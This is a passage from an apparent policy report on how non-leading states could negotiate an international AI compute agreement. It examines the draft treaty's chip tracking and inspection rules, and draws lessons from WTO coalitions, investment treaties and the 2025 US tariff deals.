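| Chip tracking | The location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, updated at least every 90 days | Total computing power, reliance on particular suppliers, and the sites of military clusters |
| Data-centre inspection | Continuous monitoring, which may include inspectors, cameras, power and network readings, and declarations of what the chips are doing | Customers' activities, business methods and the workload of government systems |
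| Reporting of training runs | All code and data before any run above 10²² computing operations | Trade secrets, medical records and confidential government data |

These rules would require many universities and hospitals, not only the largest developers, to report their work, because a cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² operations in roughly a week. The agreement would also ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

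The chip register could be the most dangerous disclosure. The draft agreement allows members to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb chips being used to develop superintelligence, and its commentary notes that chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable. A complete register is therefore also a list of targets, which for a state that cannot retaliate is the problem Coe and Vaynman model.

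The register adds more information about small clusters than about large ones. Intelligence agencies can already find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably those with 10,000, so declaring them reveals little. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 are much harder to find. Non-leading states have few very large sites, so a bigger share of what they declared might be new to the United States and China.

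Some methods would reveal less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. Another option is to connect chips with slow cables, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Inspectors could then check the cables instead of the data, much as the sensor at the Soviet plant checked only for banned missiles. But slow cables would prevent a country from using those chips for permitted training.

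More secure monitoring built into chips could eventually replace many inspection visits. According to the draft's commentary, this is likely to take another two to five years to develop, plus time to make new chips or adapt old ones. A government that signed early would therefore have to accept the most intrusive inspections.

### Other states in the 2025 draft

The draft gives the United States and China, which hold the first seats on its Executive Council, much more control than other members. The Council decides by consensus. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval, on site, for every training run above 10²² operations. A Norwegian university would therefore need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model.

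The agreement's technical body would have to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support their own verification efforts. Other members would have no such right, though the Council could invite states of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive material.

Under the draft, any member may request an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but the Council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. Under the test ban treaty, 30 of 51 votes would be enough to approve an inspection. Non-leading states could reasonably demand either rule.

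States in the chip supply chain would give up more than most. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards, and factories without adequate monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. The Council would have to unanimously approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even to other members, so either China or the United States could veto a Dutch sale to South Korea. For Taiwan, the draft suggests an arrangement like the one that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

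Ordinary members would get some benefits in return. They could keep using chips under supervision and would normally be allowed to buy more, while non-members would normally be refused. They could demand that another member explain suspicious behaviour within five days, and could send a representative to the division that classifies AI research. They could also propose amendments, but the Council would not have to consider them.

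The commentary defends this concentration of power by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading powers and that a small council can act quickly. Other states that want a seat on the Council would have to win it before signing, because the agreement has no end date and any member that leaves must surrender or disable all its larger clusters.

### Pooled inspection or separate clauses

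Under a separate clause, a state negotiates which of its sites inspectors may visit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows the advantage of tailoring terms. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that Iran might have refused a deal without this gap. The tailored terms did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018, even though the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

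In a pool, several states share inspectors and rules. A regional AI inspectorate could examine code and data and pass on only what outsiders needed to judge compliance, while American and Chinese inspectors checked its work. Each member should therefore give up less by complying, because fewer secrets would leave the region. Smaller states could also share specialists they could not afford on their own.

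Lower costs would not necessarily make the members richer. In the earlier inspection example, a leading power that knows a state's cost and makes a final offer pays only enough to cover that cost. If pooling reduced the cost from 3 to 1, the leading power could reduce its payment too. But more agreements would succeed, because some that were not worthwhile at a cost of 3 would be worthwhile at 1.

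Pool members might cover for each other. Brazil and Argentina partly addressed this risk in 1991 by creating a joint nuclear agency in which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Rivals have good reason to inspect each other strictly, but an AI pool made up of competitors would need strong rules against stealing trade secrets. Washington and Beijing would probably still insist on some inspections of their own.

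States could also combine the two approaches. They could jointly negotiate what inspectors may copy, who receives the results and how members can demand an inspection of a leading power. Each state would separately list its most sensitive sites, where the draft already allows more automated checks and less foreign access. Every government would be tempted to call too many of its data centres sensitive, so the common rules would need to limit the number.

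Time may be the biggest obstacle to a pool. The Euratom agreement came into force in 1977, more than five years after the decision to negotiate, even though Euratom already had inspectors. The AI draft gives members 120 days to register and consolidate their chips, so a new pool would need its staff and rules ready before the treaty took effect.

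## Developing-country coalitions in world trade talks

Weaker states have formed coalitions far more often in trade talks than in arms control, so their failures can be compared with their successes. Governments held these talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and, since 1995, have held them in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each round of talks lasts for years, and since the Uruguay Round (1986–1994) governments have generally had to accept or reject the results as one package.

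The WTO decides by consensus. A proposal passes if no member present formally objects, so in principle any country can block an agreement. But Patel (2007) points out in *New Faces in the Green Room* that only the strongest countries can withstand the pressure of objecting alone. Weaker countries need a coalition to make their veto usable. States without frontier AI have no such veto over an agreement between the United States and China, so they should expect less from threatening to block one.

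Coalitions also save their members work. The WTO held about 400 formal and 500 informal meetings in 2001. Three years later, 33 developing countries that were WTO members or were joining still had no permanent representative in Geneva. Coalition members can divide the subjects among themselves and brief each other afterwards.

### The Cairns Group

In the 1980s the United States and the European Community subsidised farm exports heavily, which lowered prices for other exporters. In August 1986 Australia brought together 13 of them in the Queensland town of Cairns: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Fiji, Hungary, Indonesia, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Thailand and Uruguay. They wanted the Uruguay Round to bring farm trade under GATT rules. In 1988 the group called for a freeze on subsidies and new import barriers, and for a 10% cut in support over two years.

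According to *Like-Minded Nations and Contrasting Diplomatic Styles* (Cooper, 1992), Australia did most of the Cairns Group's work. Its trade department served as the secretariat, and its GATT ambassador tracked each member's position and drafted joint proposals. Australia also stayed in close contact with Brazil, the member most likely to defect, and supported special treatment for developing countries mainly to keep the group together.

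The group's worst split came in July 1988, when Canada refused to sign its submission. Canada would accept an overall reduction in farm support, but no commitments on particular commodities. It used import quotas to protect some of its farmers and was arranging a free trade agreement with the United States. Canada needed no inducement to break ranks, because its interests had differed from Australia's from the start.

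At a ministerial review in Montreal that December, Latin American members held up agreement on other subjects because there was none on agriculture. The final agreement of 1994 limited farm subsidies and protection much more than GATT had before. However, the United States and the European Community had settled its main terms between themselves in the Blair House Accord of 1992. The group also had American support, which few later coalitions could attract, as Narlikar and Tussie (2003) note in *Bargaining Together in Cancun*. It is therefore hard to tell how much the group achieved by itself.

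### Medicines and patents

The Uruguay Round also produced the TRIPS agreement, which obliges WTO members to protect patents. A government may still issue a compulsory licence, which lets a company copy a patented drug without the patent holder's permission as long as it pays the holder. During the AIDS epidemic, many developing countries feared lawsuits or trade sanctions if they used this right. In 2001 the African Group, Brazil, India and more than a dozen other states asked for a declaration that nothing in TRIPS would prevent governments from protecting public health.

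*Reframing the issue* (Odell and Sell, 2006) describes this as a coalition without obvious power that faced large drug companies and their home governments. Its members presented the dispute as a matter of public health, while the companies presented it as one of property. Non-governmental organisations helped with legal analysis and public campaigns. The coalition was also lucky in its timing. After the anthrax attacks in the autumn of 2001, the American government itself came under pressure to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin.

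The United States tried to divide the coalition by offering the poorest countries more time before they had to protect drug patents, and sub-Saharan Africa a temporary promise not to bring cases against it. The members stayed together and got the extra time anyway, but they compromised on wording softer than their own draft. On 14 November 2001, the WTO's conference in Doha declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health.

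The declaration mostly clarified rights that governments already had. It offered no solution for countries without drug factories. TRIPS allowed compulsory licences mainly for the home market, so such a country could permit imports of a cheap copy and still find that nobody was allowed to export it. Governments agreed on a remedy on 30 August 2003, after what Matthews, a legal scholar, calls difficult and prolonged negotiations, but countries have hardly ever used it. Some developing countries later accepted tighter patent rules in bilateral agreements.

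### The Like-Minded Group

The Like-Minded Group, another coalition, did much worse at the same conference. By then it had 14 countries, counting observers, including India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya, Tanzania and Cuba. Its main demand concerned "implementation issues". According to the South Centre (2013), these included how rich countries had carried out their trade commitments, unbalanced WTO rules, and benefits that developing countries had expected in farming and textiles but never received. The group also opposed talks on investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures, known together as the Singapore issues.

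From 1998 to 2001 the Like-Minded Group refused to let rich countries gain anything until they had granted its demands. Narlikar and Odell (2006), in *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition*, contrast this with the medicines coalition's mixed strategy. The Like-Minded Group put a great deal of professional effort into the detailed proposals it submitted, but it broke up at Doha. Narlikar and Odell judge that it suffered one major loss, helped to delay another and made only small gains, especially on implementation.

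Narlikar and Tussie explain why a coalition that demands a lot and offers nothing invites divide-and-conquer offers. Its opponents can concede less by making deals with individual members. The first defection makes the others afraid of being isolated, so they leave too. A strong leader can make this worse. Smaller members of the Like-Minded Group could take a bilateral deal and still expect India to keep pressing the group's demands.

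Some members also had other interests at stake. Kenya coordinated the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) countries at Doha, and Tanzania coordinated the least developed countries. The ACP countries badly wanted a waiver that would let the European Union keep giving them trade preferences. The WTO's *Round Texts and related documents* lists that waiver among the decisions of 14 November, alongside the declaration that launched a new trade round. If Kenya and Tanzania had blocked the conference, they would probably have put the waiver at risk.

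### The G20 at Cancún

In August 2003 the European Union and the United States published a joint proposal on agriculture. It disappointed both exporters such as Brazil, which had hoped for American support against European subsidies, and countries with many small farmers, such as India, which had hoped for European support against open markets. Brazil and India drafted an alternative, which 20 countries had signed by 2 September. Five were Asian (India, China, Thailand, Pakistan and the Philippines), one was African (South Africa) and 14 were Latin American (Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Chile, Venezuela, Peru, Colombia, Ecuador, Bolivia, Paraguay, Cuba, Guatemala, El Salvador and Costa Rica). This coalition, the G20, is separate from the forum of large economies with the same name. More countries joined around the time of the Cancún conference that month. Narlikar and Tussie count Egypt and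 Kenya, while Global Policy Forum, a monitoring group, counted Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria.

The G20 wanted rich countries to cut farm support more deeply and phase out export subsidies. Its members disagreed about tariffs, so its proposal combined different ways of cutting them in a "blended formula" and exempted developing countries from having to expand their import quotas. Narlikar and Tussie credit the group's shared research with revealing such differences early enough to settle them. This required Brazil and India to be fairly open with each other about what they could not accept.

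The United States reportedly offered larger import quotas to some Central American members and threatened to slow regional trade integration. Negotiators also heard rumours that the group was collapsing, and some governments received calls at home. The G20 nevertheless survived the conference. Narlikar and Tussie think the main reason was that Brazil, China and India showed no sign of wavering, so smaller members were less afraid of being left alone.

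The conference ended without an agreement, and the immediate cause was a dispute over the Singapore issues rather than agriculture. On the last day Botswana, speaking for African states, refused to accept any of these issues, and South Korea insisted on all four. Ministers never got to agriculture that day, so nobody knows how the G20 would have responded to a serious final offer. Narlikar and Tussie believe the coalition would have held together. They also suggest that the Europeans and Americans underestimated it because earlier coalitions had given way. If they are right, both sides lost a possible deal because the G20 could not prove its resolve in time.

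Developing countries later got some of what they wanted. In 2004 WTO members dropped three of the four Singapore issues from the round, and in 2015 they agreed to abolish farm export subsidies. But they never completed the round. Narlikar, in *A Grand Bargain to Revive the WTO*, writes that almost 20 years of delay and deadlock led it to an "unmarked grave". When ministers came close to a deal in July 2008, Brazil was ready to accept it and India was not. The blended formula had hidden the conflict between exporters and importers until they had an actual deal to consider.

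### Which features went with success

| Coalition | What it offered in return | Largest developing members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairns Group | Lower barriers of its own | Brazil, Indonesia | New limits on farm support, mostly on American and European terms |
| Medicines coalition | Softer wording | India, Brazil | Declaration adopted |
| Like-Minded Group | Nothing until it got its demands | India, Indonesia | Small gains and a major loss |
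| G20 | Very little | China, India, Brazil | Stayed together, no agreement |

**Shared research.** All four coalitions produced detailed joint proposals, so research alone cannot explain why some did better. Research seems to have helped most when members used it to find out where they disagreed. Narlikar and Tussie give an example from the 1980s. A group of ten developing countries tried to keep trade in services out of the Uruguay Round and refused to discuss its draft with others. Twenty other developing countries studied services trade together, joined with nine smaller developed countries, and wrote the text that became the basis for launching the round.

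**A common minimum position.** The medicines coalition could give up some wording and still get what it mainly wanted. The Like-Minded Group had a long list of demands, each important to at least one member, so it struggled to drop any. Delegates told Narlikar and Tussie that agreeing on one common position was hard enough without also agreeing on a fallback. Narlikar and Tussie recommend that a coalition start with high demands and begin trading concessions once it has shown it is united. This is difficult in the last days of a conference unless the members have already decided what they can give up.

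Brazil's foreign minister argued that accepting the European and American text would lock in their farm policies and use up bargaining chips that Brazil might need for another 15 or 18 years. Brazil had less to lose from a failed conference than a country that depended on American quotas, because it could also pursue its complaints through WTO lawsuits and had already brought one against American cotton subsidies. A state with a complaint against a leading AI power has no comparable court to take it to.

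Odell (2010), in *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, thinks a party's view of its alternatives to a deal predicts its behaviour better than its size or power does. When these alternatives seem to get worse, Odell expects negotiators to shift from making demands to solving problems, and thinks such shifts are probably critical to breaking deadlocks. A bloc may therefore achieve more by changing what the other side expects to happen if talks fail than by repeating its demands.

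Odell lists three things that make a coalition's threat to block more believable: members with similar preferences, powerful members who might block even if their partners left, and a large membership that does not fragment. The G20 had powerful members and, to a fair degree, a large membership that held together. The Like-Minded Group broke up even though it included India, and so did the ten countries that opposed talks on services, which included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and India. A large member helps to hold a coalition together only if the smaller members expect to gain by staying.

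### How far to trust the comparison

The evidence comes mostly from case studies chosen for their interest. Odell says in *Negotiating Trade*, which contains the chapters on medicines and the Like-Minded Group, that the cases are not a random selection and do not test any hypothesis. Odell and Sell studied the medicines coalition because its success was surprising. Researchers are also more likely to notice coalitions that reach a major conference than ones that fall apart beforehand, which probably makes coalitions look more durable than they are. Steiner's later comparison, *Developing State Coalition-Building* (2021), relies on Narlikar's cases, so it is not an independent sample.

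Odell measures gains against the situation before the talks, but a government choosing how to negotiate needs to know what it would gain by negotiating alone. Perhaps Kenya or Pakistan would have done better at Doha by making a separate deal from the start. The cases don't show whether this is true, because none of them follows the same country using both methods in the same negotiation.

A state may not know the least it would accept, although the models of hidden costs assume that it does. One veteran trade negotiator told Odell that "most delegations don't know their own bottom lines". To work one out, a government would have to predict markets, other governments' reactions and its own domestic politics. An AI ministry would find this at least as hard. Pooled research might help it learn its own position as well as its partners'.

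### Tariff records from 1950 and 1951

The best quantitative evidence comes from talks that combined separate bargaining with common rules. At the Torquay Round of 1950–51, governments negotiated tariffs in pairs, but GATT's most-favoured-nation rule extended each reduction to all members. *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2020) analyses the declassified offers and counteroffers for individual products. It finds evidence that governments benefited from not having to balance concessions within each pair, and little sign of strategic behaviour.

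For example, suppose country A exports only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. No pair can strike a balanced bargain, because in each pair only one country wants the other to lower its tariffs. If each country only has to balance what it gives everyone against what it gets from everyone, all three can cut tariffs and gain.

These rules may also reduce the problem of private information. Bagwell and Staiger's *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies* uses a three-country model to identify outcomes that governments can reach by making proposals that are best for them whatever the others propose. A government then gains nothing by misleading its partners or guessing their private information. The result requires that tariffs treat all partners equally and that each country's total concessions balance. It is consistent with what happened at Torquay.

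The result suggests that good common rules can sometimes substitute for a bloc. But the Torquay talks took place long before the coalitions described here and dealt with tariffs, which negotiators can compare using trade figures. It would be much harder to decide how many chips are a fair exchange for the right to inspect a data centre.

### Outside deals and coalition discipline

A country with good access to a large market loses less if multilateral talks fail, which should let it bargain harder as a member of a coalition. But if that access depends on a powerful partner's goodwill, the partner can threaten to remove it. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (Rolland, 2007) describes how trade preferences and bilateral or regional agreements can counter coalition strategies. After Cancún, several of the G20's smaller members left, including Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru, all of which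 wanted trade agreements with the United States.

Trade preferences can also set developing countries against each other. Suppose the European Union charges a 20% tariff on sugar but lets African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) countries sell it duty-free. If Brazil persuades the EU to halve the tariff, the ACP exporters' advantage falls from 20 percentage points to 10. States with favourable AI deals might likewise resist a bloc that sought the same access for everyone.

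Outside offers also raise the suspicion that some countries join coalitions only to be offered something for leaving. Ismail, a South African trade negotiator, discusses this "defection hypothesis" and Narlikar's reply that countries would not cooperate if they all knew the others planned to defect. This is a good argument that not every member joins for this reason, but a few still could.

Later deals between other countries can also erode what a state has won, as in the earlier chip example. Bagwell and Staiger's *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism, and the Rules of GATT* finds that this danger is severe without rules. One remedy is to require that any bilateral deal leave outsiders' access to the two markets unchanged. In AI, a similar rule could stop a leading power from selling one country priority on servers that others had already paid to use.

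### Whether large members took the gains

Critics of the G20 argued that it mainly served its leaders. In *G20*, the activist writer Bullard reported that some commentators called it the "G4 plus", because India, Brazil, China and South Africa dominated it. Patel's evidence partly supports the critics. After July 2004, much of the negotiation moved to meetings of six governments (the European Union, the United States, Japan, Australia, India and Brazil) or of four, without Japan and Australia. Brazil and India had gained a place in the main talks, while most other developing countries were excluded.

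Brazil and India gained less from their place in the four-party talks than it might seem, because those talks collapsed in 2007. Smaller countries had also gained some influence. In the 1970s, fewer than eight countries usually attended the closed meetings where negotiators worked out compromises. At Doha, 14 of the 23 countries invited to the most important of these meetings were developing countries, and some came as coordinators of coalitions. Economic growth cannot fully explain this change, since the African, ACP and least-developed groups won regular seats while their share of the world economy stayed flat.

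Coordinators brief their members after closed meetings, but the members have to trust what they hear. The African, ACP and least-developed groups rotate the role of coordinator, so they can replace one who ignores their wishes. Brazil was the permanent coordinator of the G20, as Australia was of the Cairns Group. Patel suggests that members can also keep a check on their coordinator by having another member in the room. At the 2005 Hong Kong conference, Kenya was present while Egypt spoke for the African Group. A bloc negotiating over AI could insist on sending two members to every closed meeting.

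## Separate investment and tariff deals with stronger states

Many of the governments that formed coalitions in trade talks also made separate deals with the states they were resisting. The clearest case is foreign investment, where developing countries rejected one set of rules together and then accepted stricter ones individually.

### Rejected together, accepted one by one

In 1938 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told Mexico governments that seize foreign property must pay "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation. Former colonies later attacked this "Hull Rule" at the United Nations, where developing countries had a majority. In 1973 the General Assembly voted 108 to 1, with 16 abstentions, to declare that each state could decide how much to pay.

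But many of the same countries were already signing bilateral investment treaties. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959, and more than 1,000 existed by mid-1996. Most protect investors better than the Hull Rule did. A company can take the host government to international arbitration for breaking a contract or withdrawing a licence, as well as for seizing a factory.

*Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (Guzman 1998) explains the contradiction as a prisoner's dilemma among less developed countries (LDCs). A government can promise low taxes to attract a mine or factory, then raise them once the company can no longer leave cheaply. Companies expect this, so some stay away. A state that signs a treaty makes its promises believable and draws investment from rivals that have not signed. But once all have signed, they bid against one another with tax breaks and weaker regulation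 until investors get most of the gains.

Suppose two similar states compete for ten projects. If neither signs, eight projects go ahead, four in each state, and each state gains 3 per project. If only one signs, it gets nine projects and gains 2 per project, while its rival gets one project and gains 3. If both sign, each gets five projects, but competition cuts the gain to 1 per project. The table shows one state's total gain.

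| | Rival does not sign | Rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| State does not sign | 12 | 3 |
| State signs | 18 | 5 |

Each state does better by signing, whatever its rival does, so both sign and each gets 5 instead of the 12 it would get if neither signed. The world may still benefit, since two more projects go ahead. Guzman likewise thinks the treaties make investment more efficient but probably leave developing countries worse off as a group.

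This result depends on how much investment would come without treaties. If neither state signed and only two of the ten projects went ahead, each state would gain 3, so both would be better off signing. In this example, the treaties hurt the pair only if more than a third of the projects would have come anyway. Guzman admits that nobody had measured the actual share, and defends the assumption partly by arguing that no other theory explains what governments did.

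At least two theories besides the prisoner's dilemma try to explain why countries signed bilateral investment treaties (BITs). *The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* disputes the prisoner's dilemma explanation because countries joined the treaty network at different times and because a common system becomes more beneficial as more countries join. The other theory is that governments misunderstood what they were signing.

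### Evidence that states copied their competitors

*Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) tested the competition theory on treaties signed up to 2000. It estimated what made a pair of countries, one a likely source of investment and the other a likely host, more likely to sign a treaty in a given year. Its main models cover about 6,800 pairs and 1,100 treaties.

They identified a host's competitors in three ways: countries that export to the same markets, countries that export the same products, and countries with similar workforces and infrastructure. They then calculated how many treaties these competitors had on average, giving more weight to closer competitors.

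| Factor | Estimated change in rate of signing |
|---|---|
| One more treaty among competitors in the same export markets | +5% |
| One more treaty among competitors selling the same products | +11% |
| One more treaty among competitors with similar workforces and infrastructure | +4% |
| Host exports only fuels, ores and metals, instead of none | −27% to −28% |
| Host uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) credit | +39% to +44% |

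Countries that export fuels and metals signed later, which is strong evidence for the theory. If investors' demands had driven the treaties, these countries should have signed sooner, because mining companies cannot move a mine and so have good reason to want legal protection. They probably signed later because a country with rare deposits has fewer competitors than one that offers a site for a shoe factory. The IMF result suggests that some governments signed under pressure, although IMF loan conditions may also have overlapped with the treaties and made them easier to accept.

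One prediction was that countries with a poor reputation for law and order would sign more treaties, since they should need them most, but countries with a good reputation signed more. Elkins and colleagues suspect that their measure mixed the quality of the courts with the public's willingness to obey the law. A later version of *Competing for Capital* added data for 2000–2006. It found fewer new treaties overall but more among lower-income countries, and concluded that the competition theory still held.

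Some states did resist jointly, but not for long. In its guidelines, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) told members to keep the right to nationalise companies and to set the compensation themselves. Between 1987 and 1994, Jamaica, a member, signed treaties with nine countries, including Britain, Germany, the United States and China, on terms that conflicted with the guidelines. A bloc of states competing for the same data centres would face the same temptation to break with a joint position and sign separate deals.

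### Evidence that governments misjudged the treaties

*Sacrificing Sovereignty by Chance* (Poulsen, 2011) concludes from more than 100 interviews, mostly with officials, that few governments carefully weighed the costs of investment treaties. In 2001, for example, the Swiss company SGS used one to claim more than $110 million from Pakistan. Pakistan's attorney general, a leading expert on public international law, had never heard of such treaties and had to look them up on Google. The ministries could find no record of any negotiations with Switzerland. Officials had regarded investment treaties as something for leaders to sign on state visits.

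In *When the claim hits* (2013), Poulsen and the economist Emma Aisbett also studied how many treaties countries signed after investors first brought a treaty claim against them. The number signed each year fell by about 35%, after allowing for worldwide trends. Further claims against the same country had little extra effect, and a first claim against a neighbour also had little effect. Claims that a prospective treaty partner's investors had brought against other countries made no difference, although a careful government would have wanted to know about them. Poulsen and Aisbett conclude that governments often ignored the risk until they were sued themselves.

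They also reran the competition study using only the years from 1990, because most earlier treaties did not let companies sue governments. The estimated effect of one more treaty among countries selling the same products fell from 11% to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. This seriously weakens the competition explanation but does not refute it, because the new estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Officials in many countries also told Poulsen that they signed to attract investment, and they may have been competing for a benefit they overestimated.

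In *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy*, Poulsen reviews surveys in which investors rarely considered investment treaties when deciding where to invest, and he judges that the treaties have little effect on investment. They could be expensive for states, however. By 2015 investors had brought more than 600 known claims against nearly 100 states. In 2003 the Czech Republic had to pay one investor more than $350 million, as much as its annual health budget.

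The two explanations call for different remedies. States needed an agreement not to undercut one another if competition was the problem, but if they signed out of ignorance, they needed better lawyers and could each have refused the treaties alone without losing much. Costa Rica had a small, well-trained team that understood the treaties from the start, and later claims against it did not greatly change its policy. Berge and Stiansen also find that a state with a more capable bureaucracy than its partner tends to get more of what it wants in these negotiations. This is another reason for states without frontier AI to share experts, even if they sign separate deals.

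Mistakes are hard to undo once a standard text exists. In IISD's *An interview with Lauge Poulsen, author of Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2016), Poulsen says that most governments became somewhat more careful after the claims but kept the basic model. Guzman adds that existing deals change what a group can demand. Before developing countries signed bilateral investment treaties, they would have compared a multilateral treaty with having no treaty. Afterward, they had to compare it with their bilateral treaties, so even a strict multilateral text could be an improvement. An AI bloc that forms after its members have made their own deals would start from a similarly weak position.

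### Patent rules after 2001

Similarly, after the 2001 Doha declaration, the United States obtained stricter rules on medicines in trade agreements with Chile, Singapore, Morocco and several Central American countries.

Data exclusivity is the most important of these rules. The maker of a cheap copy normally relies on the original company's trials to show that the drug is safe. Data exclusivity stops the maker from using those trials, typically for five years, unless the original company agrees. A country may then have the right to override a patent but have no approved copy to buy. It can lack a cheap copy even of a drug that has no patent there.

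Negotiating as a group did not always prevent this. Five Central American countries coordinated their talks with the United States but still accepted data exclusivity, because they badly wanted secure access to the American market. The Southern African Customs Union, made up of South Africa and four smaller neighbours, did not accept it, and its talks with the United States stalled in 2006, partly over patents and investment rules. Its members could do without an agreement because an American law already gave many of their exports duty-free access. Having that alternative probably mattered more than their unity.

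In 2007 the new Democratic majority in Congress got the Bush administration to soften the rules on medicines in its trade agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. Those countries gained from a change in American politics that they had done little to bring about.

### The US tariff deals of 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Each country's rate was half the US trade deficit in goods with that country, divided by US imports from it, with a minimum of 10%. A week later he reduced the rate to 10% for 90 days for every country except China, to allow time for negotiations. The table shows what several partners had agreed by the end of 2025.

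| Partner | Rate announced in April | Rate after the deal | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% | 15%, including ordinary duties | No tariffs on American industrial goods; $750 billion of energy purchases; $600 billion of expected company investment |
| United Kingdom | 10% | 10% | More access for American beef and ethanol |
| Japan | 24% | 15%, including ordinary duties | $550 billion of investment; more purchases of American rice |
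| South Korea | 25% | 15% | $350 billion of investment, $200 billion of it in cash |
| Vietnam | 46% | 20% | Preferential access for nearly all American goods |
| Indonesia | 32% | 19% | No tariffs on about 99% of American goods |
| Malaysia | 24% | 19% | Lower tariffs; no bans or quotas on critical-mineral exports to the United States |
| Cambodia | 49% | 19% | No tariffs on American goods |
| Philippines | 17% | 19% | No tariffs on some American goods |

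The deals with the EU, Japan and South Korea also cut the separate American tariff on their cars from 25% to 15%. Britain got a rate of 10% for up to 100,000 cars a year.

The size of the reduction is a poor measure of how well a government negotiated. Cambodia's rate fell by 30 percentage points and the Philippines' rose by 2, yet both ended at 19%. The formula gave Britain a low rate because the United States did not have a goods deficit with it. New Zealand and Norway got the same 15% headline rate as the EU without making a deal, although theirs was added to ordinary duties.

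### Attempts at a joint response

The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in April 2025 not to retaliate against the US tariffs, and Malaysia, which chaired the group that year, sought a joint meeting with Trump. But ASEAN does not set its members' tariffs, and its members compete for the same factories. The US tariff rates announced for them ranged from 10% for Singapore to 49% for Cambodia, so some had much more to lose than others. Within days of the announcement, Vietnam offered to remove its tariffs on American goods.

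Vietnam announced its deal first, in early July, but its 20% rate was higher than the 19% that Indonesia, the Philippines, Cambodia and Malaysia got soon afterwards. This outcome resembles the bottom-right cell of the investment example, where every state has made concessions and none has an advantage over its neighbours. A joint refusal might still have failed, because Washington could have imposed the April rates on all of them.

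The EU was better placed to act jointly because its members have given the European Commission the power to negotiate trade for all of them, so Washington could not offer Germany a separate tariff deal. The EU approved retaliation against €93 billion of American exports but suspended it after reaching an agreement. France had wanted a tougher response, while Germany, Italy and Ireland worried about their exports. Many members also depended on the United States for defence and for help to Ukraine, and the EU's trade commissioner mentioned this dependence when defending the deal.

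In January 2026, Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed American demands for control of Greenland: Britain, Norway and six EU members. The European Parliament froze work on the trade deal, and EU governments discussed bringing back the retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. Trump withdrew the threat within days. The prospect of joint retaliation may have contributed to this, but share prices had also fallen sharply, and Trump said talks with the head of NATO had produced the outline of an agreement.

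China, by contrast, retaliated at once. It matched the American increases until its tariffs reached 125% and the American ones 145%, and it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production. In May China cut its new tariffs to 10% and the United States cut its own to 30%. After China announced much wider export controls in October, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but the two governments agreed on a one-year truce at the end of that month.

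The truce left new American tariffs of about 20% on Chinese goods, on top of older ones, so China did not get a lower rate than countries that gave in. But it did not promise hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The United States also suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. In return, China suspended its newest controls and agreed to buy American soybeans.

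### When the legal basis changed

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the country-by-country tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration replaced them with a 10% tariff on most imports, whatever their origin, under a law that caps such tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Japan, which had promised $550 billion, then faced the same general tariff as countries that had promised nothing. Some European goods faced more than the 15% the EU had agreed to, because the new tariff was added to ordinary duties.

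Even so, the deals did not collapse. The tariffs on cars and steel had a different legal basis and remained in force, so Japan, South Korea and the EU could still lose the lower car tariffs they had negotiated. Japan and South Korea went ahead with their investment plans, while the European Parliament again postponed its vote on the EU's tariff cuts. In March the administration opened investigations that could justify new tariffs on many of the same partners, which gave them another reason to keep the deals.

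South Korea's terms had already proved insecure in January, when Trump threatened to put its tariff rate back up to 25% because its parliament had not yet passed the law needed for the investments. This is Guzman's problem of broken promises in reverse. In the investment treaties, companies feared that a host state would change the terms once they had built a factory. In the tariff deals, the host is the United States, which could still raise tariffs after other states had paid for the factories they promised. A state that builds power stations for an American AI developer in return for access to its models would take a similar risk, which it could reduce by building in stages as it receives access.

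### What explains the terms

The EU's economy is nearly five times the size of Japan's and about ten times South Korea's, but all three got a 15% tariff rate. The EU's investment pledge was worth about 3% of its 2024 economic output, compared with about 14% for Japan and about 19% for South Korea. The EU's figure was also only a forecast of what private companies would invest, whereas Japan and South Korea promised government-backed money.

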